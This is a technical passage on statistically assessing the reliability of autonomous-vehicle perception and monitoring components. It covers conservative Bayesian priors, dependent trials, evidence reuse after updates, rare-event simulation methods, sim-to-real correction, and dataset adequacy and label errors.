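After 30,000 clean trials, the uniform prior behind the earlier Beta distributions gives a 95% probability that the component meets the requirement, even though it initially gives a rate below 0.0001 a probability of only 0.01% and so looks more cautious than any row of this table. The probability rises this much because 90% of the prior lies on failure rates above 10%, which a few dozen clean trials practically rule out. An assessor who held only the uniform prior's belief about the target ($\theta = 0.00001$), and could not justify the rest of the distribution, would reach just 0.015%. This is why Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, warn that uniform priors can introduce a dangerously optimistic bias when tests produce few or no failures.

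The two-point prior need not be anyone's actual belief. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, explain that it represents a critical reading of the evidence that the assessor's stated beliefs do not exclude. They add that whether a prior is conservative depends on the claim, the model and the data. The least favourable prior for a limit on the failure rate generally differs from the one for the average failure rate or for the chance of completing the next 1,000 trials without failure. Zhao and colleagues show that using the wrong one produces optimistic results.

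### Where the prior confidence comes from

A developer might support $\theta$ with simulation results, formal verification or experience with similar systems. Zhao and colleagues suggest starting with the earlier systems that passed the same kind of checks and finding what fraction of them later proved free of safety faults. The assessor would then lower that fraction to allow for doubts about the records. Where data are scarce, assessors can use formal methods for turning expert judgement into probabilities, as the US nuclear risk study NUREG-1150 did.

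Engineers are unlikely to have much prior confidence that a perception network's failure rate is as low as one in 100,000. The detector in the earlier BDD100K test missed about a third of people. Zhao and colleagues base their optimistic case on a separate safety system that uses no machine learning and can be verified by conventional means, such as one that brings the car to a stop. Their $\theta$ therefore describes the whole vehicle function, and it would be wrong to apply it to the detector.

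Zhao, Banks and colleagues try to build confidence in the network itself. They divide its error into a part that no classifier could avoid, a part due to the chosen architecture and a part due to imperfect training. Each stage of development should provide evidence that the corresponding part is small. This gives the assessor specific things to check, but someone still has to turn the results into a number.

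The developer and the regulator may disagree about $\theta$. The developer knows the system best but gains from a high $\theta$, and a regulator may doubt that previous projects resemble this one. In the example above, an assessor who believes 0.5 requires 24,400 more trials than a developer who believes 0.9. They can settle the disagreement by running the longer test if that is practical. They may also disagree about $\varepsilon$. If the 90% confidence applies only to a rate of 0.00005, the requirement rises from 8,300 trials to 14,900. Any failure-free trials that helped persuade the assessor of $\theta$ cannot count again in $n$.

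This method cannot support a claim stricter than $\varepsilon$, however long the test runs. The assessor has not said how the probability below $\varepsilon$ is distributed, so all of it could lie between the stricter limit and $\varepsilon$.

### Logs that do not separate misses from false alarms

The analysis above treats failures as a single kind of event. Salako and Muhammad examined the consequences of this in a second paper, *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (August 2026). They consider a monitor in a driverless car that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. The monitor can intervene needlessly (a false alarm) or fail to intervene when it should (a miss). The safety claim limits the sum of the probabilities of these two errors.

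In their example, the assessor is initially 90% confident that this sum is at most $1.09 \times 10^{-10}$ and needs 95% confidence in some looser limit $b$. While the monitor makes no errors, it makes no difference whether the log can distinguish misses from false alarms. Salako and Muhammad then suppose that the monitor makes $n_1$ correct decisions, which is just enough to reach 95% confidence in $b$, and then makes one error. They calculate how many further correct decisions would restore the 95%. For $n_1$ of about $9 \times 10^{11}$, the results are:

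| What the log records | What the assessor can rule out beforehand | Further correct decisions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Only that an error occurred | Either error having a probability below $10^{-15}$ | About $10^{10}$ |
| Which error occurred | Either error having a probability below $10^{-15}$ | About $10^{13}$ |
| Which error occurred | Only the sum being extremely small | No number is enough |

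The less informative log therefore makes recovery look about a thousand times easier, even though the assessor used the least favourable prior in every case.

The difference depends on how likely an acceptable monitor was to make the error. With the first log, the assessor compares a monitor that just meets the target with one that just exceeds $b$. After so many correct decisions, $b$ is less than 1% above the target, so the two monitors were almost equally likely to make an error, and one error reduces confidence only slightly.

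Suppose instead that the log contains a miss. The assessor's belief concerned only the sum of the two error probabilities, so an acceptable monitor's errors might be almost all false alarms, with a miss probability of only $10^{-15}$. An unacceptable monitor's errors might be almost all misses, with a miss probability of about $1.1 \times 10^{-10}$. A miss is 110,000 times as likely with the unacceptable monitor, and it takes trillions of correct decisions to outweigh that evidence. In the last row of the table, the assessor cannot rule out an acceptable monitor that never misses. If all acceptable monitors are of that kind, a single miss proves that this one is unacceptable.

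The figure of $10^{-15}$ is an assumption, but the result does not depend heavily on it. With $10^{-12}$ instead, the same formulas still require about $6 \times 10^{12}$ further decisions. The length of the earlier record matters more. After ten billion correct decisions, the two kinds of log require roughly 56 billion and 160 billion further decisions, only about a threefold difference. The thousandfold gap therefore occurs only with extremely long records and extremely strict limits.

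Conservative Bayesian inference gives the lowest confidence consistent with the data and model that the assessor supplies. If the log omits the type of each error, that figure may be higher than the confidence a complete log would support. Salako and Muhammad's remedy is to calculate the confidence for every possible combination of error types and report the lowest. For two errors of unknown type, the combinations are two misses, two false alarms, and one of each.

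A better log avoids this penalty when the actual combination is less damaging, but producing one takes work. If the monitor allows a manoeuvre, later recordings can show whether danger followed. If it intervenes and nothing bad happens, the intervention may have been needless or may have prevented a crash. Someone has to reconstruct what would have happened without the intervention, usually by simulation, and the reconstruction can be wrong. Salako and Muhammad do not model the uncertainty in this reconstruction.

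### Trials that are not independent

The probability of seeing no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$ only if the trials are independent. Counting whole encounters instead of single frames or people helps, but encounters on the same evening may still all go well for the same reason, such as clear weather.

In 2020, Zhao, Banks and colleagues reported a general belief that this dependence has a negligible effect when failures are rare or absent, though they wanted further study. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, found that the effect can be severe. Their model has a failure rate $x$ and a second parameter, $\lambda$, for the probability that one failure follows another. The probability of $n$ clean trials is

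$$(1-x)\left(1 - \frac{(1-\lambda)\,x}{1-x}\right)^{n-1}$$

If $\lambda = x$, the trials are independent and this reduces to $(1-x)^n$. If $\lambda = 1$, every trial repeats the outcome of the first, and the probability is $1-x$ for any $n$. A component with a failure rate just above 0.0001 would then have a 99.99% chance of passing a test of any length.

A small doubt about independence can change the earlier example considerably. Suppose that $\theta$ is still 0.9, and the assessor gives a probability of 1% to the case in which the component is just unacceptable and all trials repeat the first. The other 9% still belongs to an unacceptable component with independent trials. Confidence then develops as follows:

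| Clean trials | Confidence if trials are certainly independent | Confidence with the 1% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.957 | 0.950 |
| 44,000 | 0.998 | 0.981 |
| 300,000 | above 0.999 | 0.818 |
| 1,000,000 | above 0.999 | 0.004 |

More failure-free trials eventually lower confidence because a million in a row would be surprising even for a component that meets its target. A component with a failure rate of 0.00001 would have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of such a record. The better explanation is then that the trials merely repeat each other. Salako and Zhao prove that the conservative confidence always falls to zero eventually if the assessor allows any possibility of positive correlation between trials.

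The fall is partly a product of the method, since the real component may be far better than its target, but it is still a useful warning. Salako and Zhao suggest that a suspiciously good record may mean that the tests were too easy or that the checks on the results missed failures. An assessor can investigate both possibilities before asking for more trials. Negative correlation, where a failure makes the next one less likely, had no visible effect on their results.

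### When the conditions or the software change

The calculations also assume that the component and the mix of situations stay the same. In practice, fleets move to new roads, seasons change, and developers update the software. Salako and Muhammad warn that their August 2026 results apply only between significant changes to the component or the mix of situations.

Assessors often either reuse all of the old evidence or discard it, according to *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026). Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) offer a middle option, in which the assessor states a probability $\phi$ that the new version fails no more often than the old one. The table shows what the new version must then achieve for 95% confidence. In the running example, the old version has completed 10,000 clean trials and $\theta = 0.9$. The last column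 gives Zhao and colleagues' figures for cars whose old version has driven 69 million miles without a death.

| Confidence $\phi$ that the new version is no worse | New clean trials, running example | New miles without a death |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 1,100 | 19 million |
| 0.8 | 21,800 | 170 million |

A doubt of 1% requires fairly few further trials, but a doubt of 20% requires more than the old version's original testing did. This is because the assessor's 90% belief in the target applies only to the old version, whose record is no evidence that the new version is safe if the update made things worse. An assessor who can defend the same 90% belief directly for the new version would do better to start again, with 8,300 trials.

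Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, who published in August 2026, let the assessor hold both beliefs at once. Their example is a car that has operated in autumn and winter and now faces spring and summer. The requirement is a failure rate of at most 0.001 per scenario, and the assessor is 80% confident of 0.0001 in each season. The assessor is also 90% confident that the new season is no worse, because adverse scenarios make up 9% of driving in the new season and 14% in the old. After 200 clean scenarios in the new season, the conservative confidence that the car meets the requirement is 0.844 without the old evidence and 0.899 with 1,000 clean scenarios from the old season. Those 1,000 scenarios raise confidence about as much as 120 more from the new season would. Further old scenarios have a diminishing effect, because the 10% doubt that the new season is no worse remains.

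A new season with fewer adverse scenarios overall could still be worse for a detector that copes well with rain but fails in low sun, if low sun is more common in that season. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also keep the software fixed in their example and leave updates to future work.

For an update, the assessor needs separate grounds for $\phi$. Zhao and colleagues mention regression tests, which repeat earlier cases on the new version, and intensive simulation before release. A history of improvement is weaker support than it looks, because an improving trend can include an update that made the system worse, possibly the latest one. Butler and Finelli had another objection to such trends. In one program they examined, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, reaching their flight-control target would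 take 23 repairs, and finding the last fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

An update may leave some evidence unaffected. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) includes an analysis of each update's effect on safety, along with renewed testing. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a survey of how simulated tests differ from real driving, calls for methods that identify which claims need new measurements. If a developer replaces the braking controller and leaves the detector alone, recorded images can still support a claim about the detector, but full stopping tests need repeating. Retraining the detector can change its response to any image, so the effects are harder to contain. The survey proposes experiments that make controlled changes and compare partial with full retesting. These would count the physical tests avoided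 and the changed verdicts that partial retesting misses.

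## Estimating rare failures by simulation

Simulated encounters are cheaper and safer than real ones, so a team can run far more of them than a test fleet could drive. However, drawing encounters at random is still slow when the failure rate is near one in 100,000. Importance sampling and subset simulation need far fewer runs because they make failures more frequent in the simulation, then adjust the estimate to account for this. Neither method corrects errors in the simulator or the operational profile.

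### Why random simulation is slow

Suppose a team draws $N$ independent encounters from the operational profile and counts the failures. If the true failure rate is $p$, the relative error of the measured rate (its standard deviation divided by $p$) is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{pN}}$$

For $p = 0.00001$, an error of 10% takes about 10 million runs. Such a test produces only about 100 failures.

In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) simulated another vehicle cutting in front of a commercial driverless truck. Their 2,000 random runs took 26 hours and produced no collisions. At that rate, one machine would need about 15 years to complete 10 million runs.

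### Importance sampling

Let $f(x)$ be the probability density of encounter $x$ under the operational profile. The team chooses another density, $q(x)$, under which failures are common, and then takes four steps:

1. Draw $N$ encounters from $q$ and simulate each one.
2. Give each run the weight $w(x) = f(x)/q(x)$, which is small if $q$ produces that encounter more often than real operation does.
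3. Add up the weights of the runs that failed and divide by $N$. The result estimates the failure rate under $f$.
4. Check the spread of the weights. If a few runs carry most of the total, the estimate is unreliable.

As an example, suppose a single number, severity, describes how difficult an encounter is. It follows a standard normal distribution, and the component fails whenever it exceeds 4.265, which happens with a probability of 0.00001. The team samples from a normal distribution with the same spread, centred at 4.265, so about half of its runs fail. The weight is

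$$w(x) = e^{\,9.095 \,-\, 4.265x}$$

A failure just above the threshold has a weight of about 0.00011. A failure one unit higher has a weight of only 0.0000016, because such severe encounters are much rarer in real operation. Averaging these weights over all runs, with zero for each run that did not fail, gives an estimated failure probability of 0.00001. The weights vary little enough that about 500 runs reduce the relative error to 10%, whereas random sampling would need 10 million.

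Real encounters have many features, which makes a good $q$ harder to find. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) warns that a poorly matched sampling distribution makes the weights highly variable and the estimate inaccurate. If each encounter has 100 further features that do not affect failure, and $q$ is 20% too wide in each, the test needs about 78,000 runs instead of 500. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, note that the variance can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. They give this as the reason most such tests cover only short scenes with few other road users.

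Checking the weights does not reveal a kind of failure that the sampling missed. Suppose low sun at a particular angle also blinds the detector in one of every 100,000 encounters, regardless of severity. The true failure rate is then about 0.00002. 500 runs concentrated on high severity would almost certainly not include that angle, so the team would still report 0.00001 with an error of 10%. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) describes a similar problem in a test with three separate failure regions, where an adaptive method can easily miss the third and produce a biased estimate.

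A common safeguard is to draw a share $\alpha$ of the runs from the targeted distribution and the rest from the operational profile, so that no weight can exceed $1/(1-\alpha)$. In *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) use this limit to derive an upper bound on the failure rate that holds with a chosen confidence. They tested it on a simulated cruise control that must brake behind another car. A simplified calculation that assumed braking at 8 m/s² gave a set of starting conditions that should be safe. When braking was limited to 3 m/s², 0.845% of these conditions led to a collision. The researchers fitted a statistical model to locate the collisions and sampled that region more heavily. With this method, ten times as many runs brought the bound about ten times closer to the true rate, compared with about three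 times closer for random simulation.

The gain was smaller for a simulated drone that had to hold its height, where the learned region did not include all the failures. After a million runs with each method, importance sampling gave an upper bound of 0.0138 on the failure rate and random simulation gave 0.0143, while the true rate was about 0.0137. At that rate, a million random runs produce thousands of failures, so there was little room to tighten the bound.

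A guaranteed bound also requires many more runs than an estimate. Dietrich and colleagues' formula includes an allowance for rare large weights that the runs may have missed. At 95% confidence, this allowance alone stays above 0.00001 until the team has done more than 860,000 runs. Random testing could support the same limit with about 300,000 runs if none of them failed. The estimate needs only 500 runs because it relies on the engineers knowing where the failures are.

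### An efficient answer for the wrong profile

If the true standard deviation in the severity example is 1.1 instead of 1, the failure rate is about 0.000053, more than five times the estimate. The team's 500 runs would still give 0.00001 with an estimated error of 10%, because every weight uses the wrong $f$.

The team can check how much the assumed spread matters without running the simulator again. Reweighting the same 500 runs for a standard deviation of 1.1 gives a failure rate of 0.000053, with an error of about 9%. The team can therefore report the failure rate for every spread consistent with the evidence, but only data from real operation can narrow that range. A few hundred recorded encounters would probably reveal a 10% error in the spread, but they would provide almost no evidence about whether severity still follows a normal curve beyond four standard deviations, where all the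 failures occur.

Some methods search for failures without estimating their rate. Warner and colleagues trained two algorithms to disturb the truck's perception of the other vehicle's position. After 1,000 training runs each, one algorithm caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 runs and the other in 3.1%. The algorithms selected these disturbances to cause collisions, and the study does not reweight the percentages to reflect normal operation. Its only direct evidence about the failure rate is the 2,000 random runs without a collision, which put the rate below about 0.15% at 95% confidence.

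Even that figure depends on an assumed model of sensor noise. Warner and colleagues treat the model as the worst noise that the sensor's specification permits, and expect any sensor that meets the specification to be at least as safe as the modeled one. But their model draws a new error at each moment. A real sensor might make smaller errors in the same direction for several seconds, which could be more dangerous.

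### Subset simulation

Subset simulation reaches a rare failure through a series of more common events. If $F_1, F_2, \ldots, F_L$ are increasingly severe events, each contained in the one before, and $F_L$ is the failure itself, then

$$P(F_L) = P(F_1)\,P(F_2 \mid F_1)\cdots P(F_L \mid F_{L-1})$$

In the severity example, the team first draws encounters at random and keeps the most severe tenth, those above about 1.28. It then starts random walks from these encounters, rejecting any step that falls below 1.28, and again keeps the top tenth, those above about 2.33. The next thresholds are 3.09, 3.72 and 4.265, so the failure probability is $0.1^5 = 0.00001$. With 20,000 samples at each of the five levels, the test takes about 100,000 runs. The relative error would be about 5% if all samples were independent, but it is larger in practice because neighbouring steps of a walk are similar.

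Instead of a sampling density, this method needs a score that measures how close each run came to failure. For collisions, the score might be the minimum distance to another vehicle, but there is no obvious choice for an image classifier. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) learns the score from examples. It trains a network to separate failures from normal cases, then scores each new input by its position relative to the known failures.

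A test of the method estimated how often random disturbances to 100 images of handwritten digits change a classifier's answer. A million random disturbances per image gave an average failure rate of 0.00403. Five versions of the learned score gave averages between 0.00402 and 0.00403, while conventional subset simulation gave 0.00964.

The learned score was clearly more accurate, but the experiment does not show that it saves effort on rare failures. The most accurate version used about 667,000 classifier queries per image, while random simulation needs about 25,000 to reach 10% error at a failure rate of 0.4%. Wang and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, the estimate is at most 20 times the true probability with 95% confidence. This limits overestimates, but a safety case mainly needs protection against underestimates.

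### The gap between simulator and reality

The failure rate in a simulator may differ from the rate on the road, even if a team estimates the simulator's rate exactly. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* separates this difference from the variation between repeated runs of the same simulation. Running more simulations averages out that variation but does not remove the difference between simulator and road.

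*Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (2026) points out that realistic images do not prove that a detector relies on the same evidence in real and simulated scenes. For example, it might recognise simulated pedestrians by an unnaturally sharp outline. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) makes a similar point about simulated rain. Besides setting the right rainfall in the simulator, the team should check that the simulated rain is realistic and that it affects perception as real rain does.

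The simplest numerical check of a simulator compares its overall event rate with the rate on the road. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) gives an invented example with 17 near-misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The simulator passes if there is at least 95% confidence that the true rates differ by no more than 2 percentage points, but the calculation gives only 83%, so it fails. An improved version, with 58 near-misses in 2,000 scenarios, passes. Another 50,000 runs of that version give a rate of 2.83%, with an interval from about 2.7% to 3.0%. This interval covers only the simulator's rate, and because the check allows a gap of 2 points, the road rate could be almost 5%.

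Pairing the tests gives more information. The team stages an encounter on a test track, recreates it in the simulator and compares the two results. Suppose it does this 200 times:

| | Simulated detector misses | Simulated detector succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Real detector misses | 8 | 6 |
| Real detector succeeds | 1 | 185 |

The real miss rate in these pairs is 7% and the simulated rate is 4.5%, so the simulator underestimates the rate by 2.5 points. If 10,000 further simulated encounters give a miss rate of 4%, the corrected estimate is 6.5%, with a 95% interval from roughly 3.9% to 9.1%. The 200 real tests alone would give a wider interval, from 3.5% to 10.5%. The simulator alone would give a much narrower interval, from about 3.6% to 4.4%, but it would probably be wrong.

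Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, apply this correction to robots that handle objects, using intervals that remain valid for small samples. The correction reduced the number of physical trials needed by 20–25%, but they also show a case where the gap between simulation and reality was too large for simulation to help.

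The benefit depends on the correlation $\rho$ between real and simulated results. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, show that with $n$ pairs and $k$ extra simulations, the variance of the best estimate is

$$1 - \frac{k}{k+n}\,\rho^2$$

times the variance from the $n$ real tests alone. They measured how close a car came to other vehicles at intersections, where the correlation was above 0.9. With 138 pairs and 781 extra simulations, they estimated the average distance as precisely as 807 real tests would have done. For a four-legged robot with a correlation of 0.07, simulation gave almost no improvement.

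These studies estimate averages and common outcomes, but pairing helps much less with rare failures. Let $d$ be the probability that the real car fails in an encounter where its simulated copy does not. The real failure rate cannot exceed the simulated rate plus $d$. After 200 pairs without such a disagreement, $d$ could still be as high as 1.5% at 95% confidence. Lowering this limit to 0.001% takes about 300,000 paired tests, as many real tests as the team would need without a simulator.

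The method in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) avoids pairing. For each candidate failure rate $p$, the tester starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets against that rate before every real trial. If the rate is correct, the money has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20 units, so the tester can reject any rate for which the money reaches that amount. Simulators only help to choose the bets, so a bad simulator makes the interval of remaining rates wider but not invalid. In the paper's experiments, the method narrowed the interval by about half on average compared with existing methods. But under the method's rules, a trial without a failure multiplies the money by at most $1/(1-p)$. Rejecting a rate of 0.00001 when no failures have occurred therefore again takes about 300,000 real trials, however good the simulator is.

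Paired tests are therefore most useful for frequent events, such as missed detections and near-misses. For rare crashes, Zhao and colleagues would combine the test results with evidence that the simulator's physical models are appropriate and that its developers built it well.

### What a catalogue of scenarios can show

Much of the industry uses simulators for scenario-based testing, which puts a vehicle through selected, usually difficult situations instead of waiting for them to occur on the road. Zhao and colleagues argue that current practice has no sound rule for when to stop testing. Nobody can test every combination of speed, position and weather, and measures of coverage depend on how engineers divide such continuous quantities into steps. Even complete coverage does not give the probability of a crash on the next journey.

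Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60% of the faults would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years on average. Fixing many such faults may improve safety less than fixing one that causes a failure every five years, so the number of faults found is not enough to judge safety.

Neither scenario-based nor ordinary mileage testing is always better at finding faults. Suppose a catalogue divides its tests equally among 100 types of scenario, and a fault can appear in only one type. The catalogue tests that type ten times as often as ordinary driving would if it makes up 0.1% of driving, but only one-twentieth as often if it makes up 20%.

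*Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) estimates the remaining risk by multiplying the probability of a crash in each scenario by the crash's consequences and by how often the scenario occurs. Adding the results across the operational design domain gives an overall risk, and assessors can calculate a confidence interval for it. The scenario frequencies come from vehicles that continuously record ordinary driving.

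The earlier *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) sets a tolerable rate of harm for each type of scenario, which can be used to decide when to stop testing. Suppose the limit is one serious injury in 10 million hours and a type of pedestrian crossing occurs once every 100 hours. The vehicle may then cause a serious injury in at most one of every 100,000 such crossings, and testing of that type can stop once the evidence supports this figure. But the limit applies to each type separately. With 1,000 types, each at the limit, the total would be one serious injury every 10,000 hours, so whoever sets the limit must account for the number of types.

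The two sides disagree less than the criticism suggests. Zhao and colleagues accept that scenario tests can estimate risk if the calculation includes how often each scenario occurs, and their own formula is the same kind of sum. DNV, which provides safety assurance, accepts in *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* that such results depend on the simulator and the assumed operating conditions. It argues that this conditional evidence is still valuable when the assumptions are explicit and others can challenge them.

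That defence works for catalogued scenarios whose frequencies the team has measured, but it is weaker for scenarios nobody has listed. If 100,000 randomly recorded encounters all fit the catalogue, unlisted types could still make up to 0.003% of encounters at 95% confidence. If the vehicle failed in all of them, they alone would cause three times as many failures as a limit of one per 100,000 encounters allows.

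## Measuring whether a dataset is adequate

Engineers who build a dataset of real images must decide which situations to include, and they may have no rule for doing so. For *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten practitioners who work on critical machine-learning systems. One, an engineer who works on automated driving, asked, "How much of it (the data) should be in darkness?"

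Four of the ten interviewees said they lacked guidelines for selecting data, and selection may instead follow unwritten habits. Six said that requirements on variety or criteria for completeness were missing. One was unsure what kind of road was meant by a requirement that images contain a road. Another pointed out that ISO 26262, a safety standard for road vehicles, gives guidance on fault rates for hardware but not for software. Heyn and colleagues deliberately chose people in different roles, so their study shows which problems occur but not how common they are.

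Two years later, the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) listed the need for better tools to specify data requirements and collect data that meet them as the first gap in its research agenda. Machine-learning methods mostly assume the data already exist, whereas safety engineering starts by specifying what data it needs. Dietterich's *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* (2025) warns that collecting whatever data are available does not guarantee good coverage of real operating conditions. The error can be arbitrarily large if operation concentrates on poorly covered conditions.

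### Four qualities of data

AMLAS, the assurance method from the University of York, requires four qualities of data. Relevant data resemble what the system will meet in operation, as seen through its own sensors. Accurate data have correct labels and no harmful distortions from collection or processing. Balanced data contain enough samples of every class, such as each type of road sign. Complete data include all the conditions of concern, such as rain or glare, for every class. Paterson and colleagues apply these to their stop-sign detector:

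| Quality | Requirement | What the team did |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Only signs found on UK roads | Removed irrelevant signs, because the images came from Germany |
| Accuracy | Each box contains the whole sign, even if something hides part of it | Trained the labellers and checked a random sample |
| Balance | Equal numbers of every sign in the Highway Code | Merged rare wildlife warnings into one class and dropped surplus speed signs |
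| Completeness | Every viable combination of six conditions | Added synthetic images, because heavy rain was too rare |

Training data must be relevant, accurate, balanced and complete. The data for the final, independent check must be relevant and accurate, but Paterson and colleagues do not require them to be balanced or complete. They want this test set to over-represent difficult but realistic cases, which helps to find faults.

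*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) instead uses test data to estimate how often a component fails in operation. The estimate requires correctly labelled images that the developers have never used and that match the mix of situations in real use. A test set full of difficult cases does not match that mix, but a team can correct for this by reweighting the results.

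### Reweighting results to match real use

Suppose a team tests a pedestrian detector equally often in three kinds of weather:

| Weather | Tests | Misses | Miss rate | Share of real encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 1,000 | 15 | 1.5% | 90% |
| Rain | 1,000 | 50 | 5% | 9% |
| Fog | 1,000 | 200 | 20% | 1% |

The detector missed 8.8% of pedestrians in the test set. Weighting each miss rate $r_s$ by its share $w_s$ of real encounters gives an estimate of 2.0% for operation. With $n_s$ independent tests in each situation, the standard error of this estimate is

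$$\sqrt{\sum_s w_s^2\,\frac{r_s(1-r_s)}{n_s}}$$

which here gives a 95% interval from about 1.3% to 2.7%. Clear weather accounts for 97% of the variance because it has by far the largest weight. The team would therefore need more tests in clear weather to narrow the overall estimate, and more tests in fog to support a separate claim about fog.

The interval does not account for error in the weights. If fog makes up 3% of encounters instead of 1%, and the share of clear weather falls by two percentage points, the estimate rises to 2.4%.

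When a team has deliberately collected difficult cases, Dietterich recommends importance sampling. In one of his examples, a search for failures of a runway detector placed 57.2% of its samples in failure regions. After reweighting, the estimated failure probability was 0.58%, which agrees with the 0.6% from random sampling.

Reweighting cannot correct for differences within a situation. If the test set contains only thin fog, giving fog the right weight still leaves dense fog untested. Reweighting also cannot correct for a different camera. Paterson and colleagues argue that their cameras are comparable because the resolution is identical and the performance characteristics are similar. Photographing the same scenes with both cameras and comparing the detector's results would be a stronger check. Foreign signs are easier to check for. If a random sample of 300 images contains none, we can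 be 95% confident that at most 1% of the images in the dataset contain them.

### Label errors

Label errors limit how accurately a test can measure failures. Suppose a set of test images contains 10,000 pedestrians and the annotators overlook 100 of them, or 1%. The detector misses 10 of the 9,900 labelled pedestrians, so its measured miss rate is 0.1%. The test doesn't count any misses among the other 100. If the detector found them all, its true miss rate is also 0.1%. If it missed them all, the true rate is 1.1%, and the label errors hid ten times as many failures as the test found.

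Kläs and colleagues allow for wrong labels by adding the label error rate to the measured failure rate, which assumes that every wrong label hides a failure. This is cautious, but they note that labelling errors and model errors tend to coincide, because images that are hard to label are often hard for the model too. In their example, a component may miss at most 0.2% of stop signs, and the test has to show this with 99.99% confidence. With perfect labels, the component passes if it misses fewer than 149 signs in 100,000 images. If 0.1% of the labels may be wrong, it has to miss fewer than 64.

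Label error rates in widely used datasets are far higher than 0.1%. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) relabelled four of these datasets in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, with at least 11 people judging the class of each object. Experts then searched a sample of images for objects missing from the labels. The original labels omitted 11.1% of objects in Cityscapes and 41.5% in KITTI, both collections of street scenes. The KITTI figure includes regions that its original annotators had marked as not to be counted. The new labels still omitted 3.8% to 11.6% of objects, depending on the dataset.

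Many of the missing objects are small or ambiguous. Compared with the new labels, KITTI lacks 22,710 boxes, but only 961 of these are for objects at least 40 pixels tall on which the annotators largely agreed. Those 961 boxes still equal 2.4% of the original number of labels, far too many to support a claim about a failure rate of 0.1%.

Better labels can also change a detector's score greatly. With better labels on KITTI, YOLOv8-L's average precision fell from 74.7 to 26.7, while Grounding DINO's rose from 29.2 to 39.4, moving it from fourth to first among six detectors. Penquitt and colleagues found rankings largely stable overall, and suggest that the models trained on KITTI had adapted to its original labels. A model that has learned to ignore the same objects as the annotators will score too high when tested against their labels.

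Software can help find label errors, usually by looking for objects that a detector reports but the labels lack. Of the methods that Penquitt and colleagues compared, the most effective ranked these objects by the detector's confidence. At its best setting, it found 44% to 62% of the errors, depending on the dataset. But this method ranks an object low if the detector has little confidence in it, and the detector is likely to miss such objects in operation. An earlier paper from the same group, *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025), found that poor-quality corrections can introduce more errors than they remove.

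A random recheck gives a more reliable error rate, but it has to be large. To show with 95% confidence that annotators overlooked at most 0.01% of pedestrians, a team would have to recheck about 30,000 pedestrians and find that none were overlooked. The people who recheck the images can also overlook someone. Staged tests avoid this problem because the team knows how many pedestrians it placed in front of the car.

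### Balance and combinations of conditions

It is hard to say how balanced a dataset needs to be, even though balance is easy to measure. A pilot study by Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) examined training data in which some combinations of features were much more common than others. This imbalance sometimes lowered performance and sometimes raised it, and adding more data did not always remove the effect. A team can therefore start with an equal number of samples per class, but it still has to measure the failure rate for each safety-relevant class.

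To measure a dataset's completeness, a team can list the relevant conditions and count which combinations appear in the data. Paterson and colleagues use six conditions for the stop-sign detector. Rain, fog and glare have four levels each, while ambient light, damage to the sign and the share of the sign hidden from view have three each. The next table shows the number of possible combinations and how it grows if the team adds a seventh condition with four levels.

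| Combinations to cover | Six conditions | Seven conditions | Fewest images that could cover six conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair of levels | 183 | 267 | 16 |
| Every triple of levels | 847 | 1,579 | 64 |
| Every full combination | 1,728 | 6,912 | 1,728 |

Covering pairs takes few images because each image shows one level of each of the six conditions and so contains 15 pairs. The team can leave out any impossible combinations. In a small example from *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026), 9 tests cover every pair that occurs in a set of 34 valid combinations.

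*TestifAI* (2026) explains that this saving from testing pairs or triples relies on the assumption that most failures arise from only a few interacting conditions. Paterson and colleagues add difficult cases to their own test set, including a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. A set of images could include every pair of these three conditions and still never show all three together.

One image is enough to count a combination as covered, but it gives almost no evidence about the failure rate there. To show with 95% confidence that the detector misses at most 5% of signs in a combination, a team needs 59 independent images of it without a miss. That requires at least 944 images for all pairs and about 102,000 for all 1,728 full combinations. Testing only pairs gives a weaker result, because each pair's miss rate is an average over the other four conditions.

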